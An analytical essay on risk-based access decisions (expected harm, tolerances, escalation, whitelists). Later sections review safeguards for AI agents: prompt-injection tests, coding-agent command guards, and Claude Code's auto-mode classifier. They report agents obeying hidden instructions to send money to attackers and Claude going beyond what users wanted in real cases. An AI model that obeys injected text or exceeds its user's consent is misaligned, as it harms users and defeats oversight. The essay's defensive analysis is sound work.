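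An organisation that has only ranks can use a decision table instead of multiplying them. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software flaws, combines EPSS with other information in such tables, where people choose the outcome for each combination in advance. In access control, the table would give each impact level its own probability cut-off. Choosing these cut-offs may also be the easiest way to get a ratio scale for impact. Each cut-off is τ divided by I, so an administrator who would block at 50% in one folder and at 5% in another has implied that the impact is ten times as large in the second, without estimating either loss in dollars.

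### When the product is not the expected harm

Even with a proper scale, p × I can be wrong if "harmful" covers very different outcomes. Suppose a detector flags both adware, which does damage of 1, and ransomware, which does damage of 1,000. It gives two programs the same 10% probability of being harmful. The first program has a 9.9% chance of being adware and a 0.1% chance of being ransomware, while the second has a 5% chance of each. The expected harm is about 1.1 for the first program and 50 for the second, so no single impact weight can be right for both.

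The remedy is to multiply each kind of harm by its own probability and add the results, which requires a detector that can tell the kinds apart. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) similarly defines risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Sharma and Shah describe their three-factor formula as schematic and note that a complete version would add up the harm scenarios.

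A second error comes from averaging. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox criticised the formula then used to protect US infrastructure from terrorists, partly because multiplying the factors ignores correlations between them. Suppose half the actions in a folder have a 1% chance of being harmful and would do damage of 10, while the other half have a 9% chance and would do damage of 90. The average probability is 5% and the average damage is 50, so multiplying them gives an expected loss of 2.5. The true average loss is 4.1, because the more damaging actions are also more likely to be harmful. Weighting the damage by how often each kind of action is harmful gives I = 82 and restores the average, since 5% × 82 = 4.1. But the rule then calculates an expected harm of 0.82 for an action of the first kind, when the true value is 0.1. For individual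 decisions to be right, the impact weight has to vary with the same evidence that changes the probability.

It can still be reasonable to separate probability from damage. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged it suitable to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. That judgment leaves open which function to use, whereas Cox objects to one particular function, simple multiplication.

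The third error is counting the context twice, as happens with Khambhammettu and colleagues' main threat score. The formula ranks every pairing of a user's clearance with a file's sensitivity, ordering them by sensitivity first and then by clearance, and divides the rank by the highest rank. With five levels of each there are 25 pairings, numbered from 0 to 24, and the 0.38 above is 9/24. For a file one level more sensitive, the same user's threat score is 14/24, or 0.58. The method then multiplies this score by the organisation's ratings of potential damage, which also tend to be higher for sensitive files, so sensitivity is counted twice. The threat score is also only a rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that 58% of such requests are harmful.

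Context can properly affect both factors. If thieves target payroll files, p should be higher in the payroll archive, and I should be higher there too. But it is a mistake to raise p because the damage would be worse. A calibration check can reveal this mistake, because the detector's scores in the archive will be higher than the share of actions there that turn out to be harmful.

### Equal expected harm, unequal danger

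Suppose one action has a 50% chance of losing 2 units, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units. The expected harm is 1 unit in both cases, so the rule treats them alike. Whether that is right depends on who bears the loss and how well anyone can know the probability.

Treating the two kinds of action equally is right for an organisation that can absorb any single loss and makes such decisions very often. After 1,000 actions of the first kind, the total loss will probably be within about 60 of 1,000. After 1,000 of the second kind, the total will almost certainly be zero, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of at least a million. Even after a million actions of the second kind, there is a 37% chance that no disaster has happened and a 26% chance of two or more. A large cloud provider might make enough decisions for its average loss to be close to the expected loss, but a small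 firm could go bankrupt long before it made that many.

Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), an essay from a campaign group, makes this objection with life insurance. If someone has a 1 in 100 chance of dying this year, a $50,000 policy has an expected payout of $500 but costs more than that. People buy it anyway, because leaving their family poor is unacceptable to them. This is a good argument against measuring damage in dollars, but not against multiplying probability by damage. Losing a dollar hurts someone who is nearly out of money more than it hurts a rich person, and the impact weight can reflect that.

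The correction is often smaller than one might expect. Economists often assume that the value of money grows with its logarithm. An organisation with 10 million units should then count a loss of 1 million as about 1.05 million. An organisation with 1.1 million units should count the same loss as about 2.6 million, even though it would lose about nine-tenths of what it has. The weight grows without limit only as the loss approaches everything the organisation owns.

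Uncertainty about p seems a better reason to treat the two actions differently. If the 50% is really 60%, the expected harm is 1.2 instead of 1. If the one in a million is really one in 100,000, the expected harm is 10. Testing the first estimate takes a few hundred outcomes, while testing the second takes many millions. No detector described so far comes close to this precision. Begovic and colleagues' model scored ordinary programs at 2–8%, so with an impact weight of a million, their expected harm would be at least 20,000 and the rule would block all of them. For the largest impacts, the rule blocks every action that isn't on a whitelist, whatever the detector's output.

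The size of the loss can be just as hard to know. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few enormous losses make up much of the total. For example, if the smallest loss is 1 and the chance of a loss above x is x^−1.1, half of all losses are below 1.9, but the average is 11. An administrator who sets I from a typical incident would then set it about six times too low. If the exponent were −1, the average would be infinite, and the rule would block every action whose harm probability was above zero. The "high" rating in FIPS 199 has no upper limit, so any single number for it is especially doubtful.

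Some designers might cap the impact weight to avoid such results. With a cap of 10,000, the expected harm of the one-in-a-million action falls from 1 to 0.01, and the rule easily permits it. A cap therefore makes the rule most lenient, relative to the true stakes, for the most damaging actions. Fuzzy MLS uses a safer kind of limit, a sensitivity level above which a person must decide. This restricts what the machine may permit without understating the damage.

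The opposite adjustment is to give catastrophes extra weight, for example by raising the damage to the power 1.2. This raises the product to only 1.15 for the 50% action, but to about 16 for the one-in-a-million action. With a tolerance of 1, and a loss of 1 from each wrongful block, the organisation would accept about 16 million in wrongful blocks to prevent one loss of a million. That could be worth it if the loss is a death or the end of the company. If the loss is only a large bill, the organisation would be spending too much to prevent it and would have less money for preventing ordinary harms.

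An organisation could also stop reducing the danger to one number. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes, which differs greatly between the two actions. Krisper recommends that organisations state how large a loss they could tolerate at several probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. An access rule could follow this advice by requiring both a low average loss and a very low probability of ruin. Molloy and colleagues' limit on pessimistic expected damage is a step toward such a rule. The second requirement still needs an estimate of a very small probability, but the organisation would at least know which of its decisions depended on that estimate.

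### Judging by impact alone

If small probabilities are so unreliable, a designer might leave out the probability of harm. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security for AI agents, takes roughly this approach. It calls its risk score "strictly impact-oriented" and contrasts it with models that include likelihood. The score is the highest of three ratings: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how far its effects could spread.

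The proposed system divides a trust score by the risk score and compares the ratio with a threshold, so its decision depends on more than impact. The trust score reflects factors such as where the agent's information came from and how reliable its tools are. If the ratio is high enough, the agent acts on its own. If it is somewhat lower, a person must confirm the action, and if it is lower still, the system refuses it.

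In the paper's two worked examples, however, trust could not have changed the outcome. One reconstructs an incident from December 2025, in which a phone assistant tried to buy tickets by tapping the screen faster than any human could. Payment and messaging apps flagged it as a bot and froze users' accounts. Shi and colleagues give the action a risk of 0.9 and a trust of 0.18, so the ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2. Even with a perfect trust of 1, the ratio would be 1.11. Slowing the taps to human speed, one of their remedies, would raise the trust score but could not get the action past the threshold. In the other example, hidden text on a web page instructs an agent to transfer money. The risk is 1.0 and the threshold 1.5, so even with perfect trust the agent could not make any transfer on its own, including one its user had asked for.

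There are good reasons for this strictness. A transfer is easy to recognize, but estimating whether it is malicious means interpreting text that an attacker may have written to look innocent. A new kind of agent also has no record from which to estimate a base rate. Taking the highest of three ratings doesn't require adding or multiplying them, although they must still be comparable.

Shi and colleagues' theoretical argument that nobody can quantify the risk in advance is weaker. It rests on a theorem that no program can determine, for every possible agent and input, whether the agent will eventually do something forbidden. We could still learn from experience that about one in 10,000 actions of a certain kind is harmful. The scale problem also returns when the system divides trust by risk, because a risk of 0.9 then allows half as much as a risk of 0.45, which is justified only if a rating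 of 0.9 means twice the risk.

The main drawback of an impact-only rule is that it holds up harmless work that could have been damaging. Suppose an accounts department makes 1,000 payments a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. Each fraud loses 1,000, each wrongful block loses 10, and each review costs 2. Permitting every payment loses 100 a day on average, reviewing every payment costs 2,000, and blocking them all loses about 10,000. An impact-only rule ignores the low fraud rate that makes permitting the cheapest choice. It would also permit an almost certainly malicious program that could do only slight damage, although in Shi and colleagues' version a low trust score would catch some of these cases.

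An organisation could decide on impact alone for the few actions whose worst outcome it could not survive, as Fuzzy MLS does at its top level, and use the product of probability and impact for everything else. That group has to stay small, because if the accounts department put every payment in it, the reviews would cost twenty times as much as the fraud.

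## The tolerance: where to stop permitting, and what to do instead of blocking

Besides a probability p and an impact weight, the system needs a tolerance τ. Unlike a cut-off on p alone, a single τ sets a different probability limit for each impact weight. With τ = 10, the system blocks an action with an impact weight of 1,000 when the probability of harm reaches 1%, and an action with an impact weight of 20 when it reaches 50%. Lowering τ to 5 halves every limit, so these two fall to 0.5% and 25%.

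### Who should set it

When the only choices are to permit or block, the tolerance τ should equal B, the loss from a wrongful block. The people whose work would stop usually know this loss best. A payroll department knows how much harm a missed pay run would do, while security staff know more about what an attacker could do. Security staff who set τ alone will probably set it too low, because managers blame them for a breach but seldom for other people's lost time. So it seems sensible for the affected department to estimate B and for security staff to use that estimate to set τ.

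A single τ for a whole organisation fails because B varies between machines, as with the office laptop and the order server, and over time. Suppose an attack on the payroll archive would do 1,000 of damage, and a wrongful block loses 10 on most days but 200 on the day before pay day. The exact cut-off is 1% on most days and 17% on the day before pay day. If τ stays at 10 and a program has a 5% probability of harm that day, the system blocks it and loses 190 on average, when permitting it would have lost 50.

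An organisation that can't estimate B can instead set a limit on wrongful blocks and use the strictest τ that stays within it. This choice still implies how many wrongful blocks the organisation will accept for each prevented attack, and testing several values of τ can show that number.

### A threshold sweep for AI agents

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, published such a test in November. They built a control system that checks every action an AI agent proposes before any tool runs. It gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100:

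R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100 × (1 − trust)

Prompt risk is high when the request or the material the agent has read seems to contain malicious instructions. User risk depends on the user's behaviour, and compliance risk depends on how sensitive the data is. Trust is a score from 0 to 1 for the chain of people and programs that delegated the task. The system permits a request only if R is at most τ and the request meets four fixed rules. For example, an agent can't open another customer's data, and a delegated request needs a trust score of at least 0.65.

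The researchers generated 2,000 artificial requests. Of these, 1,093 were attacks from eight families, such as prompt injection and forged credentials, and 555 were legitimate requests that the system should permit. The other 352 had no malicious purpose but broke a rule, so the right answer was to deny them. The results for each τ were:

| τ | Attacks prevented | Legitimate requests denied | Extra denials per extra attack prevented |
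|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.65% | 3.60% | |
| 75 | 74.57% | 4.68% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 82.98% | 18.56% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 91.67% | 37.66% | 1.1 |
| 40 | 97.99% | 62.16% | 2.0 |
| 25 | 99.91% | 89.91% | 7.3 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Each step down prevents more attacks but denies more legitimate requests per additional attack prevented. At τ = 25, the system denies nine in ten legitimate requests.

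Ali and colleagues chose 75 because it was the strictest value they tested that denied fewer than 5% of legitimate requests. They add that an operator should go lower if one successful attack is worse than about 0.84 denied requests. Nearly every operator would agree that it is, so 60 is the better choice when there are twice as many attacks as legitimate requests, as in the test that produced the 0.84. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, moving from 75 to 60 would deny about 1,650 more legitimate requests for each extra attack prevented, so 75 would be better unless one attack were worse than 1,650 denials.

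At the chosen setting of τ = 90, the score blocked no attacks because none scored above 84.8, and only the fixed rules stopped any. Lowering τ to 75 blocked ten more attacks and six more legitimate requests. The user risk in the test was a random number, so a quarter of the score's weight was noise, and a real signal might allow a better trade-off. A separate test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agents that read malicious instructions, used two fixed rules and no risk score. The rules blocked 523 of 588 harmful goals and allowed every necessary step in 91 of 97 ordinary tasks.

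### What changes when the score is a sum

The score R is a weighted sum, whereas expected harm is a product, so no single factor can add more to R than its weight allows. Suppose a fully trusted user's agent reads a web page containing an obvious attack, then asks for the most sensitive data. Prompt risk and compliance risk are both 100, and the other terms are zero. The score is 35 + 20 = 55, so a risk limit of τ = 60 or 75 permits the request. The sensitivity of the data adds at most 20 points, whether the loss would be a thousand dollars or a million.

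A sum also adds points for sensitive data when there is no sign of an attack. The expected-harm rule multiplies probability by impact, so a probability near zero keeps the product near zero unless the impact is very large.

The tolerance loses its meaning too. In the expected-harm rule, τ is an amount of loss, so an administrator can compare it with the cost of a wrongful block. A score of 75 isn't an amount of anything, and only a sweep can show what it does. The sweep also has to be repeated whenever someone changes the weights. When the researchers raised the weight on trust to 40%, no attack scored above 73.6, so a limit of 75 no longer stopped any of them. (A sum can reproduce a product if its terms are logarithms, since log(p × I) = log p + log I, but these terms are not.)

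Ali and colleagues suggest a stricter τ for tools that change data than for tools that only read it. Setting τ manually in this way would have some of the same effect as an impact weight.

### Permitting with precautions

The Fuzzy MLS system of Cheng and colleagues permits an access when the risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it when the risk is above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it permits the access but takes precautions, such as closer auditing or running the program in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine. It can also charge the user for the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. Both boundaries move when the organisation's tolerance changes.

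Cheng and colleagues give no formula for the boundaries, but we can find them by comparing expected losses as before. Suppose using a sandbox adds a loss of 1 and prevents 80% of the damage, with H = 1000 and B = 10. The expected loss from sandboxing is then 1 + 200p, which is lower than the loss from permitting when p is above 0.125% and lower than the loss from blocking when p is below 4.3%. Without the sandbox, the system would have to start blocking at 0.99%. A precaution that adds little loss therefore lets people carry on with actions that are up to four times as suspicious.

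The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory recommends sorting automatic responses by their benefit and by the "regret" they could cause, meaning the disruption to the organisation's own work. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) gives these examples:

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Remove confirmed malware: already automatic almost everywhere | Deal with a compromised website the business depends on: automate only as far as the organisation's attitude to risk allows |
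| Low benefit | Block a suspicious internet address that nobody in the organisation has ever used: the best place to add automation | Disruptive response to an unconfirmed threat: investigate first |

The advice for the bottom left agrees with the formula. If nobody uses an address, B is almost zero, so the cut-off B/(B + H) is too, and the system can block on very weak evidence. The laboratory also observes that many organisations insist on approving their own automatic responses while letting an antivirus vendor take the same actions unseen. The note argues for the sorting but contains no measurements to support it.

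### Bands for commands and tool calls

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a guard of the same name for coding agents. It sorts shell commands, the typed instructions that can delete files or install software, into bands by score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and adds up evidence about what the command does, which files it affects, whether it matches a known attack pattern and how it is built. The guard permits a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more.

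Scores in between fall in the "warn" band, though the guard doesn't warn anyone. If the evidence includes something serious, such as writing to a protected folder, the guard denies the command. Otherwise it sends the command to a language model for a decision. The extra check is necessary because the score is a sum in which what a command does has a weight of 0.3, so even the most destructive command can't reach 0.35 on that evidence alone.

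In the main test, 23 of 549 commands went to the language model. Consulting it reduced wrongful blocks from six to three among 329 harmless commands, and the guard caught 76% of the dangerous commands with or without it. The three commands that were no longer blocked all copied files between machines.

The lower limit matters a great deal when the guard runs without the language model and blocks everything in the warn band. At 0.15, it caught 76% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocked 1.8% of harmless ones. At 0.10, it caught 97% and wrongly blocked 23%. The researchers chose 0.15, which had the best F1, but F1 doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. If 1% of commands are dangerous, moving the limit from 0.15 to 0.10 wrongly blocks about 100 more harmless commands for each extra dangerous one it catches. The 0.10 limit is therefore better if a missed harm is more than 100 times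 as bad as a wrongful block, which is plausible for a command that could wipe a server.

Escalating a command to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is good at judging the cases it receives. In one test, researchers had a language model write 600 commands from descriptions of attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. Without a guard, 75% of the commands succeeded. The guard cut this to 37% when it blocked the whole warn band, but only to 53% when it consulted a language model, which approved many dangerous commands. The same model had written the attacks, which may explain its leniency.

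The *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) gives each of an agent's tool calls a risk score and uses bands to decide how to handle it. A payment starts at 35 points and reading data at 0. A sensitive resource adds 15 points, a restricted one adds 45, and a request from outside the company's network adds 20. For an agent with the standard level of autonomy, the system approves a total of 39 or less, escalates 40 to 69 to a person, and denies 70 or more. It denies every request from an agent at autonomy level 0. An organisation can therefore set a different tolerance for each agent, depending on how much autonomy it wants the agent to have.

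These points mostly measure impact, though the protocol also adds points for an agent's past behaviour, which matters for harm that accumulates. In one demonstration, a small language model obeyed instructions hidden in a weather report and tried to send 9,999 to an attacker. The score was 35 + 45 = 80, so the system denied the transfer. It then denied a legitimate transfer of 50 to the user's savings account, which had the same score. If the savings account had been labelled sensitive instead of restricted, the score would have been 50 and a person would have decided.

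Fernandez tested five sets of limits on 20 cases and reports no false denials under any of them. He counted a denial as false only if the default limits would have approved the request, which assumes the default is right. Stricter limits moved approved requests into escalation, and the count leaves out the time people would spend reviewing them.

### Predicting the effect of each response

Bands assume that responses can be ranked from mild to severe. Meta dropped that assumption in a system to counter scraping, the automated copying of users' data. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue that a social network's real goal is to choose a response rather than to detect scrapers, and that a response's effect depends on the account. A CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is hard for bots) might stop one scraper but not another, and asking for a code sent by text message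 might drive away a legitimate user.

The system could disable an account temporarily, send it through a recovery process for stolen accounts, log out all its sessions or only the suspicious one, limit it to one session, or do nothing. On Instagram it could also show a warning or a CAPTCHA, or ask for a code sent by text message.

For each response, separate models predict what the account will do afterwards. One predicts how much the account will scrape, weighted by the amount of personal information collected. Another predicts how many days the account will be active, since a drop suggests that the response drove a user away. A third predicts bug reports, which people often file when the network wrongly restricts them. The models use inputs such as the account's age, its detector scores and how it reacted to earlier responses. Meta retrains them daily.

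The system then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds them up and picks the response with the lowest total loss. Here is an invented example, in which one lost day counts as much as 500 scraping requests:

| Response | Predicted scraping | Predicted days lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| CAPTCHA | 300 | 0.1 | 350 |
| Disable account | 0 | 1 | 500 |

The CAPTCHA has the lowest total. If a lost day counted as only 100 requests, the totals would be 1,000, 310 and 100, and the system would disable the account.

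The weights serve as the tolerance, but nobody has to guess them. Managers set a limit on each kind of negative effect on users, such as lost active days. A program tries different weights on the previous day's accounts and keeps those that minimise scraping within these limits. The system also adds some randomness to its predictions, so it sometimes tries responses with uncertain effects and gathers new evidence about ones it would otherwise stop using.

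Wilson and colleagues tested the system in 2023 on accounts that at least one detector had flagged, at a level where 90% of flags were correct. They assigned half the accounts at random to the existing rules. The averages per account over 14 days were:

| | Existing rules | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: weighted scraping requests | 16,700 | 6,830 | −59% |
| Instagram: days active | 2.94 | 2.98 | +1.4% |
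| Facebook: weighted scraping requests | 3,540 | 3,380 | −4.5% |
| Facebook: days active | 3.26 | 3.25 | −0.4% (not significant) |

Each group had about 546,000 accounts on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. Most of the difference between the two networks seems to come from what the new system replaced. Instagram's old rule disabled an account when a detector's score passed a cut-off and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's old rule already used the account's history to choose between disabling and account recovery. Meta had also put less work into adapting the new system to Facebook, where the system had three fewer responses to choose from.

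The Instagram result is therefore good evidence against using a single cut-off with a single response, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having milder responses available rather than from better predictions. An experiment from earlier in 2023 gives some idea of the value of extra options. When Meta added the warning on Instagram, scraping fell by 15%. Within about a month, some scrapers had learned to get past the warning, and the share of decisions in which the system used it fell from 13% to 4% without anyone intervening. In another case, a bug trapped users in an identity check that asked for photos of their faces, and the system stopped choosing that check within two days.

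The evidence that legitimate users did not suffer is weaker. Up to nine in ten of the accounts in the experiment were automated, so the averages mostly describe scrapers. If a tenth of the accounts belonged to legitimate users and each lost a tenth of their active days, the overall average would fall by only about 1%. Bug reports on Instagram rose by 12%, although this could be chance. The model that predicted these reports had larger errors than a model that always predicted zero.

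The method needs many similar cases and quick feedback. A social network sees millions of accounts and can measure scraping within two weeks. A company that faces ransomware once in ten years can't use the method to learn which response works best.

### When a classifier replaces approval prompts

Coding agents used to ask their users before running most commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can now decide instead. Anthropic calls this auto mode and made it the default for many customers in August 2026.

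Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version with two stages. A language model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says block, it looks again and reasons before deciding. The published error rates were:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
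| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real cases, Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

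The second stage reduces wrongful blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it avoids about 780 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it allows. However, a wrongful block here causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, and it stops to ask the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This low B is a reason for a low tolerance, so the first stage alone might be better for work on valuable systems, even though it would block about one in 12 harmless actions.

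Later figures are better, but they come from different tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment with human testers. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose Auto-review mode works in a similar way. The testers tried 720 times to hijack each agent through malicious content. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without any safeguard, the success rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap comes from the models themselves. Auto-review prevented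 more attacks than auto mode because far more would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

An independent test gave much worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs, and varied how precisely the user described the target. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The test focused on unclear consent, the classifier's main weakness in Anthropic's data. It would also count as misses any dangerous edits inside the project folder, which auto mode permits without running the classifier. The 81% is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, but it shows that an average miss rate is a poor guide to how auto mode handles vague instructions.

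### How well tired reviewers do

The alternative to a classifier is to ask a person, but people who must approve many actions stop reading them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

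The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. The company that ran the experiment also had a reason to prefer its classifier. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, and users' settings support the same conclusion. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically.

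Such a reviewer can make escalation worthless. Suppose the reviewer catches a share q of harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one. With the earlier values of c = 2 for a review, B = 10 and H = 1000, the expected loss from escalating is 2 + (1 − q) × 1000p. If q = 13.6%, escalating is better than permitting only when p is above 1.5%, but blocking is better still at those probabilities, so escalating is never the best choice. It becomes worth using only if the reviewer catches more than about 20% of harmful actions. If quicker reviews reduced c to 0.5, about 5% would be enough, though people who review that quickly probably miss the most.

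The value of q also depends on how often the system asks. An administrator who lowers the limit for asking sends more harmless actions to the reviewer, who then pays less attention to the harmful ones. The three-zone calculation ignores this effect, so it makes the middle zone too wide. One remedy is to let a classifier settle most cases and send only the rest to the reviewer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

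Asking users to approve larger decisions may also help. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of that difference must be because plans are easier to disagree with, but a person can judge a plan once, before the work starts, instead of reading a hundred commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. This makes sense if people pay more attention when prompts are rare and the danger is obvious, but the experiment didn't test those conditions.

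## The whitelist: exceptions that override the score

Claude Code users who write rules to approve some commands automatically are creating small whitelists. Under the expected-harm rule, adding a whitelist entry means treating the expected harm of one combination of user, program and place as zero. The system never compares p × I with τ, whether the product is 0.1 or 19.

### Why the rule needs exceptions

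A detector that measured harm accurately would need few exceptions, because it would give the payroll department's nightly encryption a low probability. Exceptions become necessary when the detector identifies a kind of activity but not its intent, as in the Linux prototype. A cut-off of 0.97 would have separated lawful encryption from ransomware in the few tests, but it would also miss slower encryption, and ransomware that used OpenSSL would presumably get OpenSSL's score. The administrator has to supply the missing information about purpose through the whitelist.

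Begovic and colleagues tested this with a policy that let one user encrypt with OpenSSL inside that user's home folder and let a second user encrypt nowhere:

| Program | User | Place | On the whitelist | Model's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | User 1 | Own documents | Yes | 0.94 | Permit |
| OpenSSL | User 1 | Shared folder | No | 0.95 | Block |
| OpenSSL | User 2 | Home folder | No | 0.95 | Block |
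| GnuPG | User 1 | Own documents | No | 0.90 | Block |

The rule layer scored all four cases at 1.00, and the decisions were the same, so the detectors did not help tell these cases apart. The last row also shows a drawback of a narrow list, since user 1 can encrypt a document with one reputable program but not with another until somebody adds an entry. The tests confirm that the system looks up combinations correctly, but they don't measure how many entries a real organisation would need. The researchers leave automatic whitelists to future work.

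### What an entry saves

Suppose a detector blocks 1,010 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful, so about 1% of its blocks are correct. If an administrator whitelists the backup, archiving and encryption jobs behind 900 of the 1,000 wrongful blocks, 110 blocks remain and 9.1% of them are correct. If the whitelist covers 990 of the wrongful blocks, half of the remaining 20 are correct, and reviewing them is a far better use of a person's time.

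This calculation assumes that no attack uses a listed combination. If one of the ten attacks does, the 90% whitelist leaves 109 blocks, of which 9 are correct. The share of correct blocks falls from 9.1% to 8.3%, which nobody would notice, but the system now misses a tenth of the attacks. The improvement in alarms is therefore the wrong measure for judging a whitelist.

A whitelist entry is worthwhile if the harmful share of the blocks it cancels is below B/(B + H), because cancelling a wrongful block saves B and cancelling a correct one loses H. With B = 10 and H = 1000, that limit is about 1%, so the entries would do more harm than good if more than about nine of the 900 cancelled blocks were attacks. In a folder where H is 100,000, a single attack would outweigh the benefit of cancelling the other 899 blocks.

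A whitelist entry applies the cut-off for a single action once, to a whole class of actions. The detector assesses each action afresh, while an entry keeps the judgement somebody made when they wrote it.

### What an attacker gains from a listed combination

Begovic and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hijack a trusted program to encrypt the disk because their whitelist entries are narrow. The system blocks OpenSSL if it tries to write outside the approved folders or if another user starts it. They say the tests in the table show that this protection works.

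The argument is right about the rest of the disk but leaves out the approved folders. If user 1 opens a malicious download, the attacker is acting as user 1, has access to user 1's files and can start OpenSSL. This satisfies every condition in the entry, and the policy as described doesn't check what started OpenSSL or why. One of the live ransomware samples ran in an approved folder, user 1's documents, and both detectors stopped it within 15 KB. That sample did its own encrypting, but if it had called OpenSSL instead, the action would have matched the first row of the table and the system would have permitted it.

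Narrow scope still makes a large difference. Suppose a company has 200 employees, each with a home folder worth 20, and a shared drive worth 2,000 that everyone can write to. An entry that lets anyone use OpenSSL anywhere exposes files worth 2,020 to an attacker who gets into any of the 200 accounts. An entry for user 1's home folder exposes files worth 20, and only to an attacker who gets into that account. A dedicated account that runs only the nightly job would be even safer, because nobody opens email attachments with it.

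The prototype also has a much wider exemption that isn't written as a whitelist entry. Databases and backup services run outside the encryption_t domain, where the detectors can't block them at any score, whichever files they write to. Other SELinux rules still apply to those services. But an attacker who took over the backup service would escape both detectors, and a backup service often has access to more files than any one employee.

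### Breadth, expiry and ownership

Organisations have long experience with a simpler kind of list, which names the programs that may run at all. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, NIST's advice on the subject, compare several ways for an entry to identify a program:

| The entry names | What else it lets in | When it needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| A folder | Any malicious file placed there, unless only administrators can write to it | Rarely |
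| A file name | Any malicious file with the same name | Rarely |
| A publisher | All of that publisher's programs, including old versions with known flaws | When there is a new publisher or signing key |
| A cryptographic hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents) | Nothing, if the cryptography is strong | At every update |

They generally favour combining the publisher's signature with a hash, but warn that this can take a lot of work to maintain. The prototype instead labels approved programs and assumes that an attacker can't change the labels. Either method stops another program from posing as OpenSSL, but an attacker can still run the genuine OpenSSL, so an entry in the expected-harm rule also needs to specify a user and a place.

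Entries also go out of date. If nobody adds the hash of a new version, the program stops working and users complain. But nobody complains when the hash of an old version with a known flaw stays on the list, so the flawed program keeps running. Lists therefore tend to grow unless somebody has the job of removing old entries.

US federal rules require a periodic review but let each organisation choose how often. For cloud services used by the government, FedRAMP requires a review "at least quarterly or when there is a change", according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*. A quarterly review could still leave an entry open for almost three months after its job has ended. An expiry date in the entry would close it automatically, but the nightly payroll job would fail if nobody renewed its entry in time.

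Someone also has to decide who may add entries. Many products let an administrator name trusted updaters, such as software that installs security patches, and whatever these install goes onto the list automatically. Sedgewick and colleagues advise choosing them carefully, because an attacker who compromises one can put anything on the list. If an organisation names too few, its own patches get blocked. They also say that running such a system takes dedicated staff, much as antivirus software does. For the expected-harm rule, it would make sense for each entry to have an owner in the department that asked for it, since payroll staff will know that the nightly job has been replaced well before the security team does.

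The guide also describes a graylist, for programs that nobody has yet judged safe or malicious. The system can ask the user about them or notify an administrator, which is a form of escalation.

### "Listed or low-risk" against "authorised and low-risk"

The expected-harm rule allows an action if it is whitelisted or if its expected harm is within the tolerance. Other systems require an action both to have permission and to look safe. In Ali and colleagues' control system for AI agents, for example, fixed rules apply however low the risk score is.

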